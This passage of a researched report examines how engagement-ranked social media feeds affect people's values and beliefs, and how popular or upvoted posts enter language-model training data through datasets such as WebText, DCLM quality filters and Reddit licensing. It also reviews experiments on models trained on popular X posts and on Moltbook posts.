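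How much this matters depends on the sample. In the 13 countries, people would have to overstate benevolence by about 0.9 points more than achievement for achievement to truly rank higher, which is a large gap on a nine-point scale. For the American students, 0.16 points would be enough. Claims that feeds neglect caring are therefore better supported when feeds are compared with the international ranking than with the American one.

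The feed experiments give better reasons to doubt that self-flattery explains everything. Someone trying to impress a researcher would hardly ask for tweets attacking the other party, yet Milli and colleagues found that selecting tweets by users' stated wishes left such attacks about as common as before. In the slider experiment, openness to change increased in users' feeds nearly as much as self-transcendence did. X users named hedonism among their top values as often as caring.

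Other results are easier to dismiss. People may say that an article on personal finance left them better off because that seems like the right answer, and nobody in that experiment had to pay the price they named. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" and by using invented people for the feed exercise. This probably reduced self-flattery, but it also meant that participants judged what was right for someone else instead of saying what they wanted.

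Social desirability probably inflates how much people say they value benevolence and want serious news, but nobody has measured the effect well. It doesn't explain well why stimulation ranks low, since wanting an exciting life isn't shameful. The best test would be to give people both kinds of feed for several months, in private, and see which one they keep. The slider experiment lasted a single session, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say they can't predict whether people would keep choosing a feed ranked by their values if they used it long term.

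## What media exposure does to human audiences

The values people report in surveys may depend on what they watch. If years of videos about success make viewers more ambitious, their values will move closer to those in the feed, and the feed will seem to reflect their values more accurately than it did at first. Media researchers have studied this influence since the 1970s, and their work covers the closest human parallel to a model that learns about people from popular content.

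### Heavy viewers and the world on television

The communication scholar George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as television shows it, an effect he called cultivation. Researchers test the theory by counting what appears in programmes and then asking heavy and light viewers about the real world, without mentioning television. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, crime was at least ten times as common in prime-time programmes as in reality. A First Look, a website for a communication textbook, reports that heavy viewers thought 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called "mean world syndrome".

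The link between media use and beliefs is consistent but weak. In five decades of research on television, the average correlation is about 0.11. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 results from 66 samples and found a correlation of 0.12 for social media. If use and strength of belief both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 means that about 54% of the heavier half of users hold a belief more strongly than the median person, compared with 46% of the lighter half.

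Hermann and colleagues found larger correlations when studies measured exposure to a specific type of content instead of general social media use. This makes sense because two people who each spend two hours a day on TikTok may have almost no videos in common, while television viewers in the 1970s had only a few channels to choose from.

The standard objection is that viewers choose what they watch. Someone who already thinks the world is dangerous may enjoy crime dramas, and someone who lives on a dangerous street may be afraid for good reason, stay indoors and watch more television. Either would produce a correlation between viewing and fear even if television had no effect. Surveys can adjust for neighbourhood, age and income, but not for every difference between heavy and light viewers.

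### Fame on television and in children's ambitions

Most cultivation research concerns beliefs about facts, such as how common crime is, but the psychologists Yalda Uhls and Patricia Greenfield studied values. In *The Rise of Fame* (2011), they measured how prominent sixteen values were in the two American television shows most popular with children aged nine to eleven, using one year from each decade between 1967 and 2007. Fame ranked first in 2007, after ranking fifteenth in most of the earlier years. Community feeling, which had always ranked first or second, fell to eleventh.

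Greenfield has a theory that technology, wealth, education and city life make cultures more individualistic, and the pair suggested that the spread of the internet had driven the sudden change. An update for 2017 complicates this explanation. MyNewsLA reported that fame had dropped to sixth and being part of a community had returned to the top five, even though social media had grown enormously in the meantime. Achievement now ranked first, as it did in the TikTok videos that human annotators labelled. Fame still ranked highest in reality shows, according to UCLA Health's *Tweens and TV*. Only two shows were used for each year, so a single hit can change the whole ranking. The 2007 shows were *Hannah Montana*, about a teenage pop star, and the singing contest *American Idol*.

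For *The Value of Fame*, Uhls and Greenfield (2011) ran focus groups with twenty Los Angeles children aged ten to twelve to find out whether they had absorbed this emphasis. Each child privately wrote down which of seven values mattered most for their future. Eight chose fame, compared with about three expected by chance. Five chose benevolence, three achievement and two community feeling.

This result can't show that television teaches children to want fame, though people often treat it as evidence of that. All the children watched videos or television every day, so there was no group with little exposure to compare them with. They had also just been talking about their favourite media, which may have made them think of famous people. The result also doesn't extend to individualistic values in general. Five of the seven options were individualistic, so random choice would have produced about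 fourteen such answers, and the children gave twelve.

Uhls then surveyed 315 children for her dissertation, *Social Media, Social Kids* (2013), which she published under the name Tehranian. Watching television and using social networks together predicted how much children wanted fame, money, status and a good image. They didn't predict collectivist values, so there was no sign that heavier users cared less about others. The measure overlaps with achievement, resources and face on Schwartz's circle, but it isn't his questionnaire and doesn't cover hedonism or stimulation. The objection about choice also applies to this survey, because a child who wants to be famous has a reason to post online.

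### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can avoid this objection by randomly assigning what people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched and those who stayed on their original feed.

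| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

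All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. The second group was about three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation) or how satisfied they were with their lives. Political opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

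Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds whichever setting they used. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed chronological. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

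This result strengthens a doubt about audits of X that use posts from followed accounts as a baseline, as Epstein and colleagues did. If the algorithm changes whom people follow, that baseline already includes some of the algorithm's effect.

### Changing the posts instead of the whole feed

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, and the effects of those differences may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied one kind of content. A language model scored political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

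The experiment involved 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. Participants used their feeds as usual for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
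| Change in warmth after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Change in anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party cool by about two degrees in three years. The effects on anger had faded by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

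A small increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them. Perhaps each added post had more effect, since the researchers chose posts that matched each user's politics. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true change from removing hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

A larger experiment found smaller effects over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. One raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from a range of credible outlets. On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable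 effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used these platforms on their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there. Changing the rankings on all devices might have had a larger effect.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments around the 2020 election and found almost no change in political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved users to a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their attitudes didn't change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources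 on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, cutting the share from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that attitudes also didn't change when the researchers showed users fewer reshared posts.

These results are weaker evidence against media effects than they appear. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effects that Gauthier and colleagues found on political attitudes were between 0.08 and 0.12, and the reduction in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was only 0.03, so the Facebook experiment could have missed effects of either size. The chronological-feed experiment also tested only the removal of an algorithm people had used for years, and on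 X, only adding the algorithm had an effect. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* also points out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the experiment the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

The experiments show that feeds can change political opinions and feelings, usually by a small amount. None measured caring, stimulation or any other basic value. For instance, X's algorithm raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't ask whether users came to care more about pleasure. Values probably change more slowly than opinions about the news, and even party loyalty didn't change in seven weeks. A few months may be too short to test whether feeds change values,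 though a whole childhood might be long enough.

### What people think other people think

A feed can also mislead people about others without changing their own opinions. People use what they see to judge how others behave (descriptive norms) and what others approve of (injunctive norms). *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives the example of students who think binge drinking is more accepted than it is, and drink more than they are comfortable with. If everyone who dislikes the drinking keeps quiet, the mistake can persist even when they are the majority.

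The most successful posts online are the easiest to see. One boy in the focus groups said his video had about 200 viewers in a year, and compared it with others that got a million views in a week. Most videos with few views would never have reached him, so he had little chance of finding out how many views a typical video gets.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional posts that favoured the user's own political side, and participants then overestimated how normal such posts were.

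Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, studied the question on a real platform, Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. They assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users.

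To measure a misperception, researchers need to know the truth as well as what people believe. A reviewer of the experiment's plan gave the example of a feed that raises users' estimates of how acceptable others find divisive posts from 60 to 70 out of 100. If the true figure is 85, the feed has made those estimates more accurate. The final questionnaire asked participants how appropriate they found toxic political posts and how appropriate they thought other people on Bluesky found them. The average answer to the first question can be used as the true figure for checking answers to the second.

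The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Its users perceived more dislike between the two parties than users of the chronological feed did. They also became worse at judging what others thought of toxic posts. They saw more toxicity but underestimated how tolerant other people were of it, which was the opposite of the error the researchers expected.

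William Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) is that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves. Northwestern's account quotes him as saying the reverse, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. This is probably a slip, because the researchers had predicted underestimation and the same account calls the direction of the result unexpected.

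The third feed made people's judgements about toxic posts more accurate, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Kellogg Insight stresses that this algorithm made no decisions about content, but Northwestern's description and the reviewers' reports both say that it pushed toxic posts down. Its users therefore saw less toxicity partly because the researchers designed it that way, and the feed wasn't a representative sample of what people post. One reviewer remarked that a random selection would have been more representative.

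None of the feeds measurably changed how often people posted or engaged with toxic content, which few did at all. According to unofficial reading notes on Fabio Giglietto's website, 13.6% ever engaged with it, and the experiment could rule out large changes in behaviour but not small ones. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with a model goes

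A model trained on popular posts is in some ways like a heavy viewer. Both form expectations about what is normal from a selection that other people's attention has shaped, without information about how that selection was made. A model trained on videos with a million views, for example, could easily overestimate how many views a typical video gets.

A persistent objection to cultivation research is that viewers' values may influence what they watch, rather than the other way around. A child who already wants to be famous may seek out *Hannah Montana*, for example. This is much less of a problem for models because they don't choose their training data. Researchers can train copies of the same model on different posts and attribute consistent differences between them to the posts.

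A model also has no offline experience to correct what it learns. Someone who thinks 5% of people work in law enforcement can count how many of her neighbours are police officers. A woman's neighbours know that she looks after her father every evening, but a model can learn this only if someone has recorded it. Novels, interviews and surveys can fill some of the gap, so the comparison with a person who only watches television fits a model trained mostly on posts better than one trained on many kinds of text.

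The small effects in human experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large the effects on models will be. Adults who spend seven weeks with a new feed already have decades of experience, while a model starts pretraining with none. If popular posts make up most of its data, they could affect it far more than they affect people.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. On Bluesky, people who saw more toxic posts thought others were less tolerant of such posts, apparently because they also saw the replies. If Brady's explanation is right, a model trained on whole conversations might learn that people object to toxic posts, which a model trained on the posts alone would miss. Counting the values in a set of posts would not reveal this difference.

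Post-training can change how a model behaves without correcting what it learned about people in pretraining. The model might give a teenager sensible advice about fame and still overestimate how many teenagers want to be famous. In the Bluesky experiment, people's beliefs about others similarly changed while their own behaviour didn't, so tests of a model need to cover both its behaviour and its beliefs about people. The effect that Gauthier and colleagues found on X persisted because users kept seeing conservative posts from accounts they had followed. A model in training doesn't follow accounts, so this result is weak evidence about whether later training can undo earlier exposure.

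## How popular content reaches AI training data

How closely a language model resembles a heavy viewer depends on what text its developers collect and discard. Popularity can influence both decisions. Developers may keep only text that users voted for, or use that text to train a filter for the rest of the web.

### Pages that Reddit users voted for

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the entire training set for GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough for the purpose, but much of its text was unintelligible and checking it by hand would have cost too much. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they instead collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This gave them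 45 million links. After they removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some low-quality text, slightly over 8 million documents remained, which they called WebText.

WebText contains the pages that Reddit posts link to, not the posts themselves or their comments. It therefore excludes a Reddit argument with thousands of upvotes but includes a dull government report if a few people liked the link. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes karma as a rough sign that users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny", but the selection rule doesn't record which of these applied.

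Three karma is a low threshold, because Reddit gives each new post one point and two more upvotes are enough. A link with three karma also counted as much as one with 30,000, and a page linked a hundred times appeared only once because the developers removed repeated addresses, according to *WebText Background* in the documentation for OpenWebText2, a public dataset modelled on WebText. The rule excluded links that Reddit users ignored or disliked, but this is much milder selection than taking the top twenty posts from an X feed.

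The choice of Reddit may have mattered more than the votes, because a page that no Reddit user linked to could not enter the dataset, however many people valued it elsewhere.

### Filters trained on upvoted answers

Votes can also shape a corpus that contains very little social media. Developers often train a classifier on examples of good text and use it to decide which web pages to keep. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes an early classifier whose examples were WebText, Wikipedia and books from the web. Reddit votes had helped select the pages in WebText, so they also influenced whether the classifier kept pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

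Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested many such filters. They started with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, filtered them in different ways and trained models on the results with the same recipe. Their best filter worked as follows:

1. The researchers gathered about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of computer-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts in "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit community where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages.
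2. They trained a simple classifier, fastText, to tell the two halves apart. In effect, it learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and scores a page by the average weight.
3. They scored the web pages and kept the top 10%.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) adds that the ELI5 examples were questions paired with their highest-karma answers.

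Suppose one page explains why bread rises, and its words have an average weight of 1.2. The classifier estimates a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77%, that the page belongs with the good examples. A woman's diary about looking after her father has an average weight of −0.8, which gives 31%. The filter would rank the page about bread higher, even if the diary is well written and nobody has ever voted on either page.

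A filter that favors one style can also change the mix of values in a corpus. In an invented example, diaries are 20% of all pages, and the filter keeps 2% of diaries and 12% of other pages. It then keeps 10% of pages overall, and diaries fall to 4% of what remains. If diaries express caring more often than explanations do, caring becomes less common in the corpus, even though the filter has no rule about it. Li and colleagues judged their filters by how well the resulting models did on tests of knowledge and reasoning, not by the values in the pages that passed.

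The filter with ELI5 among its examples did better in the tests. The scores below combine 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

| Examples of good text | Score of the resulting model |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, which consists of pages that Reddit users voted for, did worst, so upvotes alone are unlikely to explain the top filter's success. The question-and-answer format probably matters more, and OpenHermes has that format without any votes. This comparison tests OpenHermes and ELI5 only as a pair, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

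The filter may also have learned little about what makes an answer popular. Its ordinary examples were random web pages, not ELI5 answers with few votes, so it could tell the two sets of examples apart by recognising friendly explanations, which low-scoring ELI5 answers may also contain. Karma affects the filter only to the extent that top-scoring ELI5 answers differ from other ELI5 answers. Training a second filter on random ELI5 answers and comparing the pages the two filters keep would measure that difference. A reward model trained on upvotes learns about popularity much more directly.

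Even so, those examples have wide influence. Fewer than 200,000 examples from ELI5 helped select a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to this corpus made small test models slightly worse on average, so developers who follow the recipe have little reason to add them.

*GneissWeb* (2025) builds a training corpus with the same classifier and a second one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, includes ELI5 among its examples of good text, alongside teaching materials, synthetic textbooks and text that a language model had scored highly. It then uses the classifier's own choices as examples for the next round of training. These additions reduce the influence of the original votes and increase that of language models'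 judgements.

### Licences and platforms that train their own models

A developer can also get posts directly from a platform. Reddit has sold OpenAI and Google licences worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for the right to train AI models on users' posts, as CFi.CN's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026) reported in July.

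It is unclear whether Reddit will renew Google's licence. Google's AI summaries answer questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit and see its advertisements. CFi.CN reported that renewal talks had stalled, and Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) described Reddit as debating whether to renew. Reddit announced no new licence with its results on 30 July, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to comment on the status of any agreement.

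Data licences bring in a small part of Reddit's income. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and $48 million from everything else, including data licensing. Reddit is nonetheless restricting other ways of getting its data. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported on 1 October that the company planned to retire its RSS feeds in November and close its older public data interface in March 2027. Companies with licences would keep their access, while outside researchers may find it harder to check what those companies receive.

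Companies that own a platform don't need to buy a licence for its posts. X's terms of service have allowed AI training on users' posts since November 2024, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought X in March 2025. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union. Google said in June 2025 that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos, but it didn't say how it chooses them. Popularity could be one criterion, as could picture quality or the rights Google holds.

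### On a popular site, but not necessarily popular

None of these arrangements shows that the models learn mainly from popular posts, since a full copy of Reddit includes comments that nobody upvoted. Suppose 1,000 comments reply to questions about family arguments, and 100 of them have at least three karma. If caring appears in 10% of those 100 and in 20% of the other 900, it appears in 19% of the comments in the full copy, but in only 10% of the comments kept by a developer who requires at least three karma.

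Votes usually come with the posts, so a developer with a licence could apply such a threshold or give popular posts more weight. A platform's owner could also use its private records, such as how long each person watched a video. The companies' announcements don't reveal whether any of them does this.

Popular posts can also enter a web crawl several times, because news sites and blogs quote them. Developers remove nearly identical pages, but ten articles about the same viral video differ enough to stay in the dataset. A model might then be trained on ten accounts of the video even though its developer didn't select anything for popularity.

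### How much comment text survives

Most sites with comment sections are not social media platforms, and their comments reach training sets through web crawls. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text remains after extraction and filtering. They searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then applied the extraction and filtering steps used by the developers of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The table scales their rates for genuine comments to a million crawled pages.

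| Stage | Rate | Pages with comments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comments survive text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Page passes the filters | 7.2% | about 1,800 |

In tests with short comments that the researchers wrote themselves, 5.5% of pages passed the filters. The researchers used this rate to reach their overall estimate of 0.13%, or about 1,300 per million. Most of the loss comes from filtering, which uses a learned quality score and rules about features such as length, repetition and language.

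The overall estimate is a share of the pages crawled, not of the finished training set, and the filters also remove most pages without comments. If pages with and without comments passed the filters at the same rate, about 2.4% of the pages in the finished set would contain comments (3.4% × 71.9%). Comments could therefore be a noticeable part of the training data even if few of the crawled pages contribute any.

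Popularity among readers plays little direct role here because the filters keep or remove whole pages. Whether a comment is kept depends on whether the article above it passes, not on how many likes the comment has. The estimate is a poor guide to posts on X or TikTok. Many sites block crawlers, and Common Crawl saves pages before their scripts have run, so it misses comments that load later. Graf and colleagues tested a single open pipeline and note that the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

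### What developers do not disclose

The best records of training data cover older models and openly documented ones. Even for GPT-2, OpenAI withheld the full dataset and, according to OpenWebText2's documentation, never disclosed some of its cleaning steps. In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that details of training sets were becoming rarer. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, for example, let anyone download the models but described the training data coarsely at most.

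To estimate how popular content affects a deployed model, an outsider needs to know what share of the model's training data was selected by engagement. For example, if caring appears in 10% of engagement-selected content and 20% of everything else, how often it appears in the training data overall depends on that share.

| Engagement-selected share of the data | Caring in the whole training set |
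|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 15% |

Audits of feeds could supply the 10% figure, at least for one platform and period, but only the developer knows which row of the table applies. The licence fees show that Google and OpenAI want Reddit's posts, but not how many tokens they train on. Some of the posts' value also comes from chatbots looking them up to answer questions, and a post used this way need not have been in the training data.

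The order of training also matters. Near the end of training their largest model, Li and colleagues switched to a mix in which 70% of the text had passed a stricter version of the filter, so the model finished on pages that most resembled OpenHermes and ELI5. Two developers could use the same pages in different orders, or repeat different parts of them, and their lists of sources would be identical. To estimate the effect of popular content on a commercial model, outsiders would need to know its data sources, the examples behind its filters, any thresholds for votes or views, and when and how often the developer used each part of the data. For an openly documented model, they can look up much of this and train another copy without the upvoted examples to see what changes.

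## What models learn when trained on popular content

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same language models on different posts from X and compared the results. Training on popular posts made the models worse at reasoning, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed anything like their values.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Brain rot is slang for the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content. To test for something similar in language models, Xing and colleagues took a million posts from 2021 to 2023 and measured each one's popularity by adding up its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" set held posts shorter than 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, which about 3% of posts reach. The control set held posts longer than 100 tokens with no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

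The team gave four chatbot models continual pretraining on one of these sets or on a mixture of both. The models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The team then trained each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of computer-written instructions and answers, because continual pretraining makes chatbots worse at following instructions.

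The headline result comes from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. When Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it got 72.1% right if trained on the control posts, 69.3% if trained on an even mixture of control and junk posts, and 57.2% if trained on junk alone. About four fifths of the loss came as the share of junk rose from half to all of the posts. The other three models scored 3.9 to 6.7 points lower when trained on junk than when trained on control posts.

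The junk-trained Llama gave an answer with no reasoning in about 75% of the questions it got wrong. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from a habit of replying briefly rather than a lost ability. When the researchers didn't ask for written reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 46.2% to 41.6%.

### Popularity, length and ordinary posts

The junk posts were both popular and short, so the main comparison can't show which trait mattered. Xing and colleagues trained more copies of Llama 3 8B to find out. The table also includes a test of finding information in long texts and a rating of how far the model complied with harmful requests (lower is better).

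| Training material | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Unpopular, long posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Popular, short posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Unpopular posts of any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular posts of any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Long posts, popular or not | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
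| Short posts, popular or not | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Popularity mattered more than length for the science questions, lowering the score by 16.6 points (from 70.7 to 54.1), compared with 10 points for length. The popular posts were about average in length. Those above the threshold made up 2.84% of the million posts and 2.86% of the tokens, while posts with no engagement were about 9% shorter than average. For harmful requests, length mattered more, making a difference of 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity.

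The row for random posts is the most useful for judging engagement as a way of selecting data, because random posts are what a developer would get without selecting. The model trained on popular posts of any length scored 12.7 points lower on science questions and 6.2 lower on long texts than the model trained on random posts. But it went along with harmful requests less (71.2 against 83.1). Selecting by popularity seems to have made this model worse at reasoning and, on this one test, safer. This comparison combines two of the team's tests, and each score appears to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

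The results for random posts also show that the main comparison, between junk and control, exaggerates the effect of selection. The control set was unusual because its posts were longer than 100 tokens, and only about 1% of all posts are that long. On long texts, the gap between junk and control was 18.7 points, and the gap between random posts and control was already 13.3. For harmful requests, the gaps were 20.8 and 15.1 points. On science questions, random posts did no more damage than ordinary web pages.

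It is unclear which feature of popular posts weakens reasoning. Xing and colleagues point out that even a badly written post can become popular if it comes from an influential account, and popular posts may also cover different topics from unpopular ones. The result therefore doesn't show that likes measure some harmful quality of the text. It is still a fair warning about selecting training data by likes, because a developer who did so would also be selecting for those accounts and topics.

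### Personality scores

The experiment used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes everyday situations and records how often a model picks the response typical of a given trait. The experiment did not measure any of Schwartz's values. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Trait and training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy: original model | 2.2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
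| Psychopathy: control posts | 39.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Psychopathy: junk posts | 75.7 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| Narcissism: control posts | 21.9 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| Narcissism: junk posts | 47.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| Agreeableness: control posts | 75.3 | 84.7 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| Agreeableness: junk posts | 64.3 | 82.0 | 72.8 | 79.2 |

Llama's psychopathy score of 75.7 is weak evidence about the effect of popularity, because the score also changed a lot after training on the control set of long posts that nobody liked or answered. On that set, Llama's score rose from 2.2 to 39.7, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 0.8. Llama's score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk, as it was lower at half junk (29.4) than at none.

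Agreeableness is the trait here that most resembles caring, and it fell in all four models, by 2.3 to 11 points. The junk posts were also angrier and more negative than the control posts, which fits what Milli and colleagues found about the tweets that Twitter's algorithm promoted. These results are the experiment's best evidence that popular posts could make a model less caring, but they are only suggestive because the team reports no personality scores for the models trained on random posts or on popular posts of any length.

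A second definition of junk is more relevant to the common guess that boastful posts in feeds make a model boastful. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality, and its instructions for spotting junk listed clickbait and conspiracy theories, as well as lifestyle posts that flaunt personal success and exotic holidays. If the guess is right, training on this junk should have raised narcissism. Narcissism instead fell in three of the four models, though only slightly in two of them, and agreeableness rose in all four. The set is a poor test of the guess because it mixes boasting with spam and misinformation, but the results don't support it.

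### Attempts to repair the models

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the Llama model trained only on junk. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers raised its error rate. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did.

More training helped only a little. The researchers tried up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web pages. The best result was still 17.3 points below the original model on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts, and its rating for harmful requests was 17.4 points worse. The researchers conclude that the damage is "deeply internalized".

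This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Meta had put Llama 3 through far more extensive post-training than Alpaca can provide, so Alpaca's failure to restore the original model doesn't show that better data would also fail. The damage also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the junk-trained model scored 87.6 on long texts and the control model scored 91.9. At ten times the usual rate, even the control posts badly damaged the model, which scored 40.3, compared with 11.6 for the junk-trained model.

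Larger models may be affected too. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 dropped from 57.8% to 52.7% on ARC-Challenge after training on junk. That test had no control posts, though, so some of the drop may come from continual pretraining in general.

### Ordinary Reddit posts

A study of a very different platform also found that ordinary posts can cause much of the harm to models trained on them. Moltbook resembles Reddit, except that AI agents (programs that act largely on their own) write the posts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text would harm future models. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a chatbot model from Alibaba, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and other copies on the same number of Reddit posts.

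The original model chose the true answer to 36.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After increasing amounts of training on Moltbook, the score fell to between 23.1% and 18.7%. Copies trained on Reddit did about as badly, scoring between 20.9% and 21.4%. Without the Reddit comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed the drop on the AI agents.

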